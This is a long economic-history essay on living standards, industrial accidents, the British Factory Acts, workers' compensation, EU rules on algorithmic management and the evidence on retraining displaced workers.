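*Industrialization, health and human welfare* (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2022) reports that English life expectancy at birth rose by five years between 1760 and 1800, then stagnated until 1850. It was 41.7 years in 1841, according to UnHerd (2019), but varied widely by place. William Farr, the statistician at the office that registered deaths, calculated a life expectancy of about 45 years for mostly rural Surrey, 37 for London and 26 for Liverpool. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998) estimated that life expectancy in the largest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s. Civil registration of deaths began only in 1837, so the 1820s figure is less certain.

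National life expectancy can stagnate even if it falls in no town. Suppose life expectancy is 45 years in the countryside and 30 in towns. If the share of people living in towns rises from 20 to 35 per cent, the national average drops from 42 years to about 40. Towns were growing very fast. UnHerd reports that during the 1820s Manchester grew by 47 per cent, West Bromwich by 60 per cent and Bradford by 78 per cent.

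Most of the excess deaths in these towns had little to do with factory work. Liverpool was a port with few mills, yet its death rate was among the worst in the country. Infectious diseases spread through dirty water, sewage and crowded rooms, and they killed mainly small children who had never entered a factory. In Edwin Chadwick's 1842 report on sanitary conditions, the average age at death in Manchester's professional and gentry families was 38, the same as in farm labourers' families in rural Rutland. It was 17 in Manchester labourers' families and 52 in Rutland gentry families.

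Average age at death is a poor measure of health, because a fast-growing town has many young children and therefore many child deaths. That exaggerates the gap between Manchester and Rutland, but it can't easily explain why Manchester's gentry died so much younger on average than Rutland's. Factories damaged their workers' health through cotton dust, long hours of standing and machine accidents, but these harms affected far fewer people than the diseases that affected everyone in a town.

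Factories still contributed indirectly to deaths in the towns, because people moved there for the jobs. But owners' choice of machines did not determine whether a town had sewers. *Some dimensions of the 'quality of life' during the British industrial revolution* (Crafts, 1997) calls urban mortality the least satisfactory aspect of well-being in the period and suggests that towns had trouble paying for local public goods. Clean water and drains had a high upfront cost and benefited the whole town, but the ratepayers who would have paid could often buy better housing for themselves.

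In Alcoy, a textile town in Spain, men's real wages rose by 9 per cent between 1877 and 1900 while their life expectancy fell from 33.1 to 32.3 years (Gallardo-Albarrán and García-Gómez 2021, *Growth or stagnation?*). Migrants had crowded into a narrow valley, and working-class districts held about 2,500 people per hectare. After 1900 the town invested in urban infrastructure, and life expectancy rose to 35.1 years by 1910 even though real wages fell by 11 per cent.

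### The dispute over heights

Adult height depends partly on how well people ate and how often they were ill as children, so historians have used it to measure living standards without price data. The main British evidence comes from measurements of soldiers and marines. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory concluded in 1990 that men's heights rose among those born up to about the 1820s and then fell for several decades. John Komlos reanalysed much of the same data and found that the decline had begun in the eighteenth century.

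They disagreed largely about how to correct for the army's minimum height. Suppose men average 65 inches, with a standard deviation of 2.5 inches, and the army takes nobody below 65. Its recruits will then average 67.0 inches. If the army needs more men and lowers the limit to 64, its recruits will average 66.4 inches, more than half an inch less, although heights in the population have not changed. Historians can estimate the missing part of the distribution, but the result depends on the method and on how strictly recruiting sergeants enforced the limit.

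Correcting for the minimum height doesn't account for who volunteered. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz argued in 2017 that taller men tended to be healthier and to have better civilian prospects, so fewer of them enlisted when civilian pay rose. Recruits could therefore get shorter while living standards improved. This doesn't prove that the population's heights held steady, because the size of the effect depends on how strongly enlistment responded to pay, which is hard to measure for Britain. Studies of convicts have also found a decline, but convicts are a selected group too.

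Even a real decline in heights would not show that factories caused it. Disease in crowded towns stunts children as well as killing them, and expensive food stunts children in villages too. Crafts thinks that participants in the debate have given heights too much importance, and the problems with the samples support that view. The mortality figures are better evidence of what happened to health.

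### One index for pay, life, hours and inequality

Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong (2021), in *Optimism or pessimism?*, weigh longer hours against longer lives by measuring both in terms of consumption, following a method that the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow published in 2016. They ask by what percentage someone's consumption would have to change to make life in one year as good as life in another.

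Gallardo-Albarrán and García-Gómez give the formula for the version they used in Alcoy, which leaves out working time:

welfare = life expectancy × (value of being alive + log of consumption − half the variance of log consumption)

How much a longer life counts depends on the value placed on each year of it, which researchers estimate from the extra pay workers demand for risky jobs. Gallardo-Albarrán and García-Gómez start with a modern American estimate of $6 million per life saved, then reduce it sharply because people in poorer societies accepted danger for much less extra pay. They base the reduction on evidence about American workers between 1940 and 1980. With the resulting value, a 1 per cent rise in life expectancy is worth about as much as a 1.3 per cent rise in consumption.

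The last term in the formula is the penalty for inequality. Someone who might be born into any position in society loses more from an income below the average than they gain from one equally far above it, so a wider spread lowers the value of the same average income. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, runs from 0 if everyone has the same income to 1 if one person has all of it. Under the method's assumption about how incomes are distributed, a rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.45 to 0.50 counts as much as a 9 per cent cut in everyone's income.

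The English index adds a term for working time. In Jones and Klenow's method, the value of an hour of leisure comes from what people give up by working. Each additional hour of work lowers welfare more than the one before because less leisure is left.

In this index, English welfare fell by about 0.3 per cent a year between 1760 and 1800. Gallardo-Albarrán reports that real wages fell almost as fast and that the five extra years of life more than made up for this, but that longer hours and rising inequality turned the gain into a loss. After 1800, wages grew, hours and inequality stopped rising, and health stagnated. Welfare rose by about 0.7 per cent a year until 1850. The think tank AIER gives the total rise from 1800 to 1850 as 39 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for GDP per person. Because of the earlier loss, welfare in 1850 was only 22 per cent higher than in 1760, which is equivalent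 to a steady rise of about 9 per cent over a forty-year working life.

### How much depends on the weights

The fall in total welfare before 1800 is sensitive to the weights. In a rough reconstruction, if life expectancy rose from 35 to 40 years, better health added about 0.4 per cent a year to welfare at the value used for Alcoy. Wages and total welfare each fell by 0.3 per cent a year, so hours and inequality together must have lowered welfare by about 0.4 per cent a year.

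| Change to the calculation | Welfare, 1760–1800 (per cent a year) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.3 |
| Halve the value of a longer life | −0.5 |
| Double the value of a longer life | +0.1 |
| Halve the cost of longer hours and inequality | −0.1 |
| Leave out hours and inequality | +0.1 |
| Let real wages rise by 0.3 per cent a year | +0.3 |

The choice of wage series, in the last row, could change the result more than any other adjustment in the table. In the figures Crafts compiled, real wages rose by 9 per cent between 1770 and 1800, or about 0.3 per cent a year, though the two periods don't match exactly.

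The index may also overstate the costs. Its figures for working time come from men, and women's paid hours in London rose much less. Its penalty for inequality fits the question badly, because the index starts from workers' average pay. If landlords grew richer while a labourer's pay stayed the same, the index would show a fall in his welfare even though his own life had not changed.

However, much of the gain in health may have gone to people who were not yet workers, because life expectancy at birth rises a great deal when fewer babies die. In Alcoy, Gallardo-Albarrán and García-Gómez found that most of the improvement in welfare disappeared when they used life expectancy at age 15 instead of at birth. If the same was true of England, someone already working in 1760 would have gained much less from better health than the index implies.

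Gallardo-Albarrán (2016) used an earlier version of the method in *A composite perspective on British living standards during the Industrial Revolution* and got a more favourable result. He found welfare gains throughout 1781 to 1851, from better health until the 1810s and mainly from wages after that. He concluded that real wages usually understate the improvement in welfare. His later start date probably explains some of the difference, because it leaves out twenty years in which working hours may have been rising fast.

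The rise after 1800 depends much less on the weights, because most of it came from wages, while hours, inequality and life expectancy changed little. Crafts's figures show a similar increase, with real wages rising by 37 per cent between 1800 and 1850. But they rose by less than 3 per cent in the first twenty years, so people who stopped working around 1820 saw almost none of the gain. It is also uncertain whether the improvement continued until 1850. *British wellbeing 1780-1850*, the Economic History Society's summary of related research, reports that worsening health halted it in the 1840s.

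Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong acknowledge that their index leaves out education, pollution and the social costs of the factory system, so it does not count the loss of independence that Thompson described. To cancel the whole gain between 1800 and 1850, that loss would have to be as bad as a 28 per cent cut in income for the average worker. This is hard to believe for the country as a whole, because even in 1851 most people did not work in factories, but easier to believe for a home weaver who went from setting his own hours to tending someone else's machine.

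## Dangerous work and the late arrival of safety law

A spinning wheel at home stopped when the spinner did, but in a mill one steam engine or waterwheel drove the machines through a long iron shaft under the ceiling and leather belts. An operative could disconnect her own machine, but the shaft and belts kept turning until someone stopped the engine or waterwheel, and they could pull a worker in by a sleeve or by the hair. Such accidents killed far fewer people in the mill towns than disease did, but nearly all the victims were workers, and for most of the nineteenth century they and their families bore most of the cost.

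### Why the early years of a machine are dangerous

Owners packed machines close together and left shafts and gears uncovered, because guards cost money and got in the way of oiling and cleaning. Workers were often new to machinery. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, argues that the first cotton mills employed mostly children because adults without factory experience got relatively little done there. Some children crawled under the moving carriages of spinning mules to pick up waste cotton.

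Steam boilers were dangerous for similar reasons. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes a complaint that boilers under factories were often in the charge of inexperienced men and went "without any inspection whatever". When the boiler of one bobbin factory burst, the building collapsed onto the playground of the school next door and killed eight children. Later boilers had stronger metal and better safety valves, but Parliament did not require regular examination of factory boilers until 1901.

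Before 1844, mill owners had no duty to report accidents, so it was hard to tell which machines did the most harm. Dock work between 1899 and 1939 suggests how good reporting can help make work safer. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Reducing the dangers of dock work* (2026), British officials sorted dock accidents so finely that each category held only a few deaths a year, and inquiries used the figures to identify hazards. Annual deaths fell from 115 to 69, but these are counts, so part of the fall could reflect fewer dockers.

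Injured workers could sue their employers, but British judges made it very hard to win, starting with an 1837 case in which a butcher's assistant, hurt when an overloaded van broke down, lost his claim against his employer. American courts followed the same rules, which Fishback and Kantor (2000) set out in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*. The worker had to prove that the employer had been negligent. Even then, the employer could avoid liability by showing that a fellow worker had caused the accident, that the injured worker had known the risk when taking the job, or that the injured worker had been careless too. In a mill with hundreds of workers, an employer could blame many accidents on a fellow worker. In England, a dead worker's family could not claim until 1846, because the courts held that nobody could put a value on a man's life.

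Few people got to court. Fishback and Kantor cite Bartrip's finding that British workers knew little of the law and lacked the money to use it. In the United States, a final decision could take four years, and witnesses were afraid to testify against their employer. Surveys of American families who had lost a man in an industrial accident in the early 1900s found that about 43 per cent received nothing from the employer. The average payment, including families who received nothing, was 56 per cent of one year's earnings, while the lost wages were worth ten to twenty years' earnings. In Pennsylvania, two-thirds of the families spent more on the accident than the employer paid them.

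Depending on the survey, investigators blamed the employer for 0.2 to 47.8 per cent of accidents, so a system based on fault would have left most of the cost with workers even if it had run perfectly. Small payments therefore don't prove that the courts misapplied the law.

### Whether dangerous jobs pay more

Economists since Adam Smith have argued that wages can make up for danger. If two jobs are otherwise alike, the employer with the riskier one has to pay more to fill it. This wage premium for risk also gives owners a reason to make work safer, because an owner who installs guards can hire people for less. Some legal scholars defend the rule about known risks on these grounds, arguing that a worker who knew the danger could bargain for a premium and spend it on accident insurance.

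The wage premium for dangerous work need not be large. In Oregon's factories in the 1910s, about 1.9 workers in every 1,000 died in accidents each year. If each death cost the family ten to twenty years' pay, a premium of 1.9 to 3.8 per cent of wages would cover the expected loss, though it would not compensate for injuries or for the value workers place on their own lives.

For this to work, people must know the risk before they take the job and have a safer job they could take instead. Neither was true of many early mill workers, because there were no accident figures, and displaced spinners and children had little choice of job. Insurance was also hard to buy. Fishback and Kantor's next chapter, *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (2000), reports that in 1919 the insurer Aetna would insure some coal miners against accidental death for no more than $250, but physicians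 for up to $10,000. Only one in ten working-class households surveyed in 1917–19 had an accident policy.

The theory has support where its conditions hold better. When American states began requiring employers to compensate injured workers, non-union wages in three dangerous industries fell by part of the cost, and union wages fell by less. Such a fall would be expected if pay had already covered some of the risk. Econlib, an economics reference site, puts American wage premiums for danger at about $120 billion in 1990, more than 5 per cent of all wages. According to the legal reference site FindLaw, analysts disagree about whether such premiums are adequate but generally agree that workers get no premium for most health risks.

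### The Factory Acts

Parliament began with the pauper apprentices whom parishes had sent to the mills.

| Act | Whom it covered | Who enforced it | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in cotton and wool mills: 12 hours a day, no night work, some schooling | Unpaid visitors whom magistrates appointed | Children who lived with their parents |
| 1819 | Children in cotton mills: none under 9, 12 hours a day under 16 | Magistrates, with no inspectors | All other industries |
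| 1833 | Most powered textile mills: none under 9, 9 hours a day under 13, 12 hours under 18 | Four paid inspectors | Adults; guards on machines |
| 1844 | The same mills: guards, and a 12-hour limit for women | Inspectors, with surgeons who investigated accidents | Men's hours; other industries |
| 1847 | The same mills: 10 hours a day for women and for people aged 13 to 18 | Inspectors | Men; shift systems |

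The 1802 Act targeted mills on remote rivers, which housed apprentices from distant parishes. As steam power let owners build in towns, they hired local children instead, so the Act soon missed most of the children it might have helped. The 1819 Act covered local children in cotton mills but left enforcement to magistrates. In the mill districts these were often the owners' friends or relatives, and prosecutions were rare.

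In 1833 Parliament created inspectors who worked for the central government and could enter a mill without the owner's consent. Four inspectors, with a few assistants, had to cover about 3,000 mills. They had trouble establishing children's ages because England did not register births until 1837. Surgeons certified ages from height and appearance, and families that needed the money had good reason to claim that an eleven-year-old was thirteen. Parliament left men out of the law's protections because most members thought an adult man could negotiate his own terms.

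The 1844 Act was the first to deal with machinery. Owners had to fence flywheels, waterwheels and any shafts that women or children might pass near, and could not have women or children clean these parts while they were moving. They also had to report any accident that kept a worker away past nine o'clock the next morning. An inspector could bring a claim on an injured worker's behalf, which spared the worker the cost of going to court. But the Act also lowered the minimum age from nine to eight, in exchange for limiting children under thirteen to about half a day's work and requiring them to attend school for part of the remaining time.

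Mill owners fought hardest against fencing overhead shafts. In 1855 they formed an association to resist the rules, and a writer in Charles Dickens's magazine called it the Association for the Mangling of Operatives. The next year Parliament limited the duty to fence to the parts that women and children were likely to touch, so a shaft that only men worked near could be left unfenced.

Some owners also resisted the Ten Hours Act of 1847 by running their engines for longer than ten hours and bringing women and teenagers in and out in relays, which inspectors could not track. After a court allowed relays in 1850, Parliament fixed the hours between which women and teenagers could work and, as a concession to owners, raised the weekday limit to ten and a half hours. Men still had no legal limit, but many got a shorter day anyway, because a mule spinner could do little without his young assistants.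 Parliament did not extend the Acts to potteries, match factories and other trades until the 1860s.

### Compensation without fault

The Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 required employers to pay for any injury that arose out of and in the course of the job, regardless of fault, unless the worker had been guilty of serious and wilful misconduct. A disabled worker received up to half pay, at most £1 a week, starting in the third week. If a worker died, the dependants got three years' earnings, with a minimum of £150 and a maximum of £300.

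The Act covered railways, mines, quarries, factories, engineering works and larger building jobs. It left out farm labourers, seamen, domestic servants and anyone who fell ill from their work without having an accident. Parliament added farm workers in 1900, and most other employees and several industrial diseases in 1906. Factory inspectors had no part in enforcing the Act. Workers made their own claims, and arbitrators or county court judges settled disputes. Employers did not have to insure, so workers might receive nothing if their employer went bankrupt.

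Forty-three American states passed similar laws between 1911 and 1921. In most states, payments to the families of workers who died ranged from two to eight years' earnings. The share of families who received nothing fell close to zero.

Compensation could also prevent accidents, because it changed what they cost the employer. In a factory with 500 workers and Oregon's death rate, about one worker would die each year. If better guards halved the deaths, the owner's annual saving would depend on what he had to pay each victim's family.

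| What the employer pays for a death | In years of the worker's pay | Annual saving from the guards, in years of one worker's pay |
|---|---|---|
| American average under negligence law | 0.56 | 0.3 |
| New Jersey's 1911 law | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| The whole of the family's lost wages | 10 to 20 | 4.7 to 9.5 |

If the guards cost as much each year as one worker's pay, the owner would buy them under New Jersey's law but not under the old rules. Even New Jersey's law covered only an eighth to a quarter of the loss, so some guards worth having would still look too expensive to the owner. Insurance weakened the incentive further, because most employers paid premiums that rose only partly in line with their own accidents.

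### Whether the laws made the difference

Work may have become safer because laws forced employers to change, because workers refused dangerous jobs as they grew richer, or because machines became safer for other reasons, such as reliability. Any of these would lead to a long fall in deaths. *How factories were made safe* gives a rate of about 220 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in American iron and steel in 1907 and 26.3 in 2019. The same period brought compensation laws, federal safety rules, much higher pay and automated mills, so the fall alone cannot show which explanation is right. The causes also overlap, since an employer who has to pay for accidents has more reason to buy a safer machine.

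The timing of changes is more useful evidence, because a law should produce a sudden change in the trades or places it covers, while rising incomes should work slowly and everywhere. Historians have debated the roles of law and income mostly in the case of child labour. In *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, Nardinelli (1980) challenged the view of E. P. Thompson, who had called the exploitation of children "one of the most shameful events in our history". Nardinelli concluded that the Acts at most hastened a decline that higher family incomes and new machinery were already bringing about.

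Some evidence suggests that regulation did not start the decline in child labor. Galbi found that children's share of cotton factory jobs fell significantly before the 1833 Act, as mills gained a supply of adults who had grown up with factory work. Carolyn Tuttle and Simone Wegge, whom the economics blogger DBx quotes in *Quotation of the Day* (2024), date the peak in child employment to the 1830s and the first enforceable law to 1847. The 1847 date is hard to defend, because inspectors were prosecuting mill owners under the 1833 Act well before then. If that Act counts as enforceable, a peak in the 1830s is equally consistent with regulation having caused the decline.

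The inspectors' returns suggest that the law mattered in the short run. Children under thirteen made up about 13 per cent of cotton factory workers in 1835, when the 1833 Act was only partly in force, and about 5 per cent in 1838. Some of this drop must reflect families lying about their children's ages. The share rose again to about 14 per cent by 1874, during the years when the law let children start at eight and work half days. Real wages grew strongly for much of that time, which counts against the idea that parents took their children out of the mills simply because they were earning more. The share fell after Parliament raised the minimum age to ten and made school compulsory.

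Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, objects to Nardinelli's method of treating child labour as a sensible choice by families. She questions how well a theory of individual choice describes the decisions that sent small children into such workplaces. Her objection is strong for pauper apprentices and for families without a working father, but it doesn't by itself show how much the Acts changed. You and Tertzakian (2025), in *Child labour and industrialization*, may help answer that question because they use the age certificates and school attendance records that the Acts required cotton factories to keep.

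Accidents are harder to study than child labour. *Factory fatalities and regulation in Britain, 1878–1913* (Bartrip and Fenn, 1988) concentrates on deaths and treats the British figures for other accidents as unreliable. Parliament kept changing what owners had to report. From 1844 they had to report an injury if the victim could not return to work by nine the next morning, and in 1878 the limit became 48 hours. More inspectors and, after 1897, the prospect of compensation also increased reporting. A rise in reported injuries could therefore mean that the law was working. American officials also struggled with underreporting before compensation, and those in Minnesota wrote incredulous letters to firms that claimed to have had no accidents.

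The United States offers a better test, because states changed their laws in different years and deaths are hard to hide. In 1976, the economist James Chelius found lower death rates from machinery under workers' compensation than under negligence law. But in articles published in 1986 and 1987, Price Fishback found that coal mining deaths rose after states introduced compensation.

Fishback and Kantor suggest that the difference came from how much it cost employers to prevent accidents. A factory owner could fence a shaft once and have a foreman watch the whole room. Coal miners worked in scattered underground chambers, where a foreman might come by once a day, and most were paid by the ton, so they lost earnings while propping up the roof. It was probably cheaper for the owner to pay compensation than to supervise every chamber, and miners whose families now had some protection may have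 taken slightly more risk. Fishback and Kantor call this speculation, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which guards are worth buying only if they cost less than the payments they prevent.

Employers also influenced the laws themselves. In *The Irony of Reform*, Fishback (2005) found that large American firms weakened safety legislation and its enforcement between 1869 and 1930 in some industries but not in others.

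### Rules for software that supervises work

Software now does part of the overseer's job. It can assign tasks, set shifts, measure output and recommend discipline, which lawyers call algorithmic management. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) cite an October 2026 survey in which 42 per cent of small and mid-sized EU companies already used artificial intelligence or algorithmic management. They also cite research linking algorithmic performance monitoring to strain and exhaustion, although firms that already work their staff hard may be the most likely to install it.

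The system can also penalize workers for refusing dangerous jobs. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli 2026) reports that Human Rights Watch interviewed app-based drivers in about a dozen countries, and that drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Many such drivers and couriers are self-employed on paper and have no sick pay or injury insurance, so when they are injured they bear much the same losses as a mill hand did before 1897.

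The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 presumes that people are employees if a company controls the work they do through its app, unless the company proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that firms wrongly treat one platform worker in five as self-employed. Companies must tell workers how automated systems judge them and consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. Only a human may suspend or dismiss someone. For employees, companies must also assess the risk of accidents and mental strain from the software and may not use it to put them under undue pressure.

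A directive takes effect through national laws, and a worker generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that 23 of the 27 member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for those laws. Simet and Bacciarelli had listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as ready the day before, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, adds Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for the delay, but workers in the 23 late countries must meanwhile rely on older laws, which are not always weak. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

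The AI Act also covers ordinary workplaces. It classes as high-risk many systems that recruit, promote or dismiss people, allocate tasks according to their behaviour, or monitor their performance. Suppliers will have to manage the risks and make human oversight possible, and employers will have to tell workers that such a system is in use. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 but have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The delay was partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. The Council gave it final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer workers' emotions,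 except for medical or safety reasons.

Aloisi and De Stefano point out that an employer could obey all of these laws and still set unreasonable targets. The directive covers only platform work, the AI Act excludes software outside its definition of AI, and data protection law covers personal information, not the pace of work. EPRS's *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026) adds that no EU law sets requirements to prevent mental strain at work.

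The Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management, and one of its vice-presidents hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December 2026. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments before and during a system's use, keep employers responsible for software they buy, and let unions bargain over a system's design. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. If the Commission adopts the act, Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on the text, and if it is a directive, each government would then have to write it into national law.

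## Retraining and the move to new work

Safety laws and compensation help people who still have a job. A worker whose trade has disappeared needs a new job, which requires an employer willing to hire them, the skill to do the work, money to live on until the first wage, and the freedom to live where the job is. If any of these is missing, the move can fail even when it would leave the worker better off.

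Wood's figures for cotton show how this could happen. In 1820 a handloom weaver earned 99 pence a week and a factory worker 124. Suppose a weaver needed eight weeks without pay to reach a mill town, find a job and learn the work. He would lose 792 pence, or £3 6s, and recover it from the higher wage in about 32 weeks. But he would need eight weeks' income in advance, and few weavers in 1820 had savings or anyone who would lend to them.

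### What British workers lacked

The example also depends on a mill hiring him, and mills preferred women and children. A hand spinner in Norfolk or the Cotswolds had a better chance of being hired but lived a hundred miles or more from most of the jobs.

Poor relief made a long move riskier, because only the parish where people had a legal "settlement" had to support them. People usually took their father's settlement, or gained one by marrying, serving an apprenticeship, working for one employer for a year while unmarried, or renting property worth £10 a year. A weaver's family in a cheap rented room in Manchester met none of these conditions. Until 1795 a parish could remove newcomers who merely seemed likely to need relief. After that it had to wait until they asked for it, so a family could work in a town for ten years and still face removal in a slump. Parliament first protected people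 who had lived in a parish for five years from removal in 1846.

Contemporaries disagreed about how many people the settlement law kept at home. Adam Smith thought that hardly a poor man in England reached forty without suffering under it. The clergyman John Howlett replied that Sheffield, Birmingham and Manchester could not have grown so fast if it had stopped people from moving. Some home parishes also sent money to their people in the towns, because that cost less than bringing them back. Howlett was probably right about young single workers, who had little need of relief. The law was a greater threat to a man of forty with small children, whom the mills were also least willing to hire.

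Governments made small attempts to move people. In 1827 the Commons' Select Committee on Emigration, in a report reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, blamed the distress in some manufacturing districts partly on the switch from handlooms to power looms. It favoured helping weavers emigrate, but Parliament did not pay for a general scheme. From 1835 to 1837 the new poor law authorities ran offices in Manchester and Leeds that found mill jobs for families from southern farming parishes. They moved several thousand people before a trade slump ended the scheme. Mill owners asked for large families with children old enough to work, so these vacancies, too, were mainly for the young.

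Apprenticeship, the usual way into a skilled trade, was also hard for adults. It typically began at about fourteen and lasted seven years. The family often paid the master a fee, and the apprentice got food and lodging but little or no pay. A weaver who started at thirty-five would have finished at forty-two, with little or no income to feed his family until then. Engineering workshops paid well and were short of skilled men, but they trained boys. Parliament ended compulsory apprenticeship in 1814, which removed a legal barrier for adults but gave them no other way to learn.

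### The commission on the handloom weavers

Weavers asked Parliament to support their pay rather than help them leave the trade. Commons committees examined their case in 1834 and 1835, and the MP John Maxwell then told the House that it involved "almost the existence of a million of people", according to Hansard. His supporters wanted legal minimum piece rates, based on what local manufacturers already paid. Parliament refused, and in 1837 the government appointed a royal commission instead. Hansard records that another motion that December called on the House to raise weavers' wages enough for them to live comfortably, or else cut taxes on necessities.

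The economist Nassau Senior, the commission's main author, completed its report in 1841, according to the website History of Information. He and Chadwick had earlier complained, in the *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834*, which led to the new poor law, about people who wanted abuses ended but objected to any change that caused immediate inconvenience. The weavers' report took a similar line. It attributed low pay to an excess of weavers and rejected minimum rates because no law could make buyers pay more for cloth that a power loom produced cheaply. It recommended lower duties on imported food and better schooling, and it advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

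The diagnosis fits the evidence that the trade was overcrowded well before power looms were numerous. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, defends the refusal to intervene on the ground that handloom weaving was "already doomed". This is a good argument against propping up weavers' pay, which would have encouraged more people to stay in the trade, but not against paying weavers to retrain or move. Cheaper bread helped everyone a little, and schools helped the weavers' children. The commission advised weavers to leave the trade, but neither measure gave a forty-year-old weaver an income while he learned other work.

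### Learning the new machines

The economist James Bessen argues that people could learn the skills for the new machines only by working on them, so even a weaver with money and time could not have studied for factory work in advance. His evidence comes mainly from the cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts. In his 2015 book *Learning by Doing*, he estimates that an American weaver at the end of the nineteenth century produced about fifty times as much cloth per hour as one at the start, so machines had removed some 98 per cent of the labour in each yard.

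Better looms account for only part of this growth. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, modelled the physical work of a weaving room and used records of the major inventions to separate the sources of growth. Adding more equipment per worker explained very little of it. Almost all of it came from changes in technique that saved labour, and much of that saving came from weavers' new knowledge and skills rather than from inventions. A weaver who could repair a broken thread quickly, and see trouble coming on one loom while working at another, could look after more looms.

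In 1842, Lowell mills began giving each weaver three looms instead of two. This raised output per weaver by half without any new invention, if the looms ran as well as before. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, found that the change would have been unprofitable earlier. The first weavers were mostly literate farm girls who stayed only for a time. After 1842 the mills increasingly hired local people, including illiterate and Irish workers, who learned more slowly but stayed longer.

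An example with invented figures shows why length of stay mattered. Suppose a beginner on three looms spoils or delays $20 worth of cloth before she is fully skilled, after which the third loom earns the mill an extra $2 a month. The mill breaks even after ten months of skilled work, loses $8 if she leaves after six, and gains $28 if she stays for two years. A mill will therefore invest in training only where it expects workers to stay.

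Bessen uses the same reasoning to explain why weavers' pay lagged so far behind their output. Early mills used different machines and methods, so a weaver's skill was worth most to the mill where she had learned it. Her employer didn't have to pay her much more than a beginner, because no other mill would. As looms and working methods became standard, an experienced weaver could earn more at other mills, so her employer had to pay for her skill.

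Bessen's account, in which learning raised output and standardisation raised pay, is a plausible explanation for why pay started rising only decades after the machines arrived. But these effects are hard to separate from other causes, since railways and new industries were also competing for workers by then. His evidence that learning raised output is stronger than his evidence that standardisation raised pay. Learning on the job would also have done little to help displaced workers, because the people who learned were the ones the mills had chosen to hire.

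### Measuring whether retraining works

Governments now pay for much of the help that British weavers lacked. Its effect is hard to measure because people choose to retrain. Those who sign up may be more determined than those who don't, and they often sign up just after their pay has dropped. Their earnings would then have partly recovered without the course, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the course's effect.

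Random assignment avoids this problem. The US Department of Labor's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) reports a trial of the two main federal programmes, one for low-income adults and one for workers who had lost their jobs. The trial covered people who enrolled between late 2011 and early 2013 in 28 randomly chosen areas. One group could get basic services such as job listings, a second could also get one-to-one help from staff, including advice and assessments, and a third could get all of this plus funded training.

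Help from staff raised earnings by 20 per cent over 30 months according to surveys, or by 7 per cent over 36 months according to official wage records. The researchers detected no further gain from offering funded training. Only about 40 per cent of those who trained for a particular occupation found work in it.

The training result is weak evidence because many people who were refused funding paid for a course themselves or found money elsewhere. As a result, 50 per cent of the group with funding trained, compared with 41 per cent of the group that had only staff help. If a course raised a trainee's earnings by 10 per cent, this nine-point difference would raise the funded group's average earnings by only about 0.9 per cent, which a study of this size could easily miss. The US Department of Labor calls the evidence on training inconclusive, and notes that unemployment averaged about 8 per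 cent in 2012 and that many areas ran out of training money.

Programmes that train people for a particular industry have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised evaluations covering 6,465 people, most on low incomes and without a degree. The programmes prepared people for jobs in fields such as health care, computing and manufacturing, and worked closely with employers. In the three studies with long follow-ups, the treatment groups earned 12 to 34 per cent more than the control groups in the latest year of data. One of these programmes, Project Quest in San Antonio, supported students through one to three years of college, and the gain was still 15 per cent in the eleventh year.

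The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment. Per Scholas, a New York provider that trained computer technicians, raised the share of participants working in its target field by more than 40 percentage points. Over five years its participants earned $28,661 more than the control group, at an extra cost of $4,459 each. Katz and colleagues give much of the credit to certificates that many employers recognise. Transferable skills raise pay, as Bessen argues of standard skills, but firms provide too little training in them because a competitor can hire the worker afterwards.

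These programmes also screened applicants for motivation and basic skills before assigning them at random, so the comparison is fair, but the result applies only to people who would pass the screening. Even with screening, one of the four providers in the WorkAdvance study, St Nick's Alliance, produced little gain.

### Workers who lost a job or an ability

Most people in the sector programmes were trying to get into better work, which is a different problem from losing a trade. The closest American equivalent to help for the weavers is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people whose employers cut jobs because of imports or moved work abroad. It offered about two years of training, worth about $10,000 a year, and extended unemployment benefits of about $15,000 a year. It stopped accepting new petitions in 2022, when its legal authority lapsed.

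Some of the officials who decided whether a layoff qualified were more lenient than others, and cases were assigned to them almost at random. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) could therefore compare similar workers whose chances of approval differed. Using records of about 300,000 workers, he found that those who got help gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training but had earned about $50,000 more after ten years. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In counties with high unemployment, the help made people about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 percentage points more likely to change industry, so it encouraged some of the movement that the poor law had discouraged.

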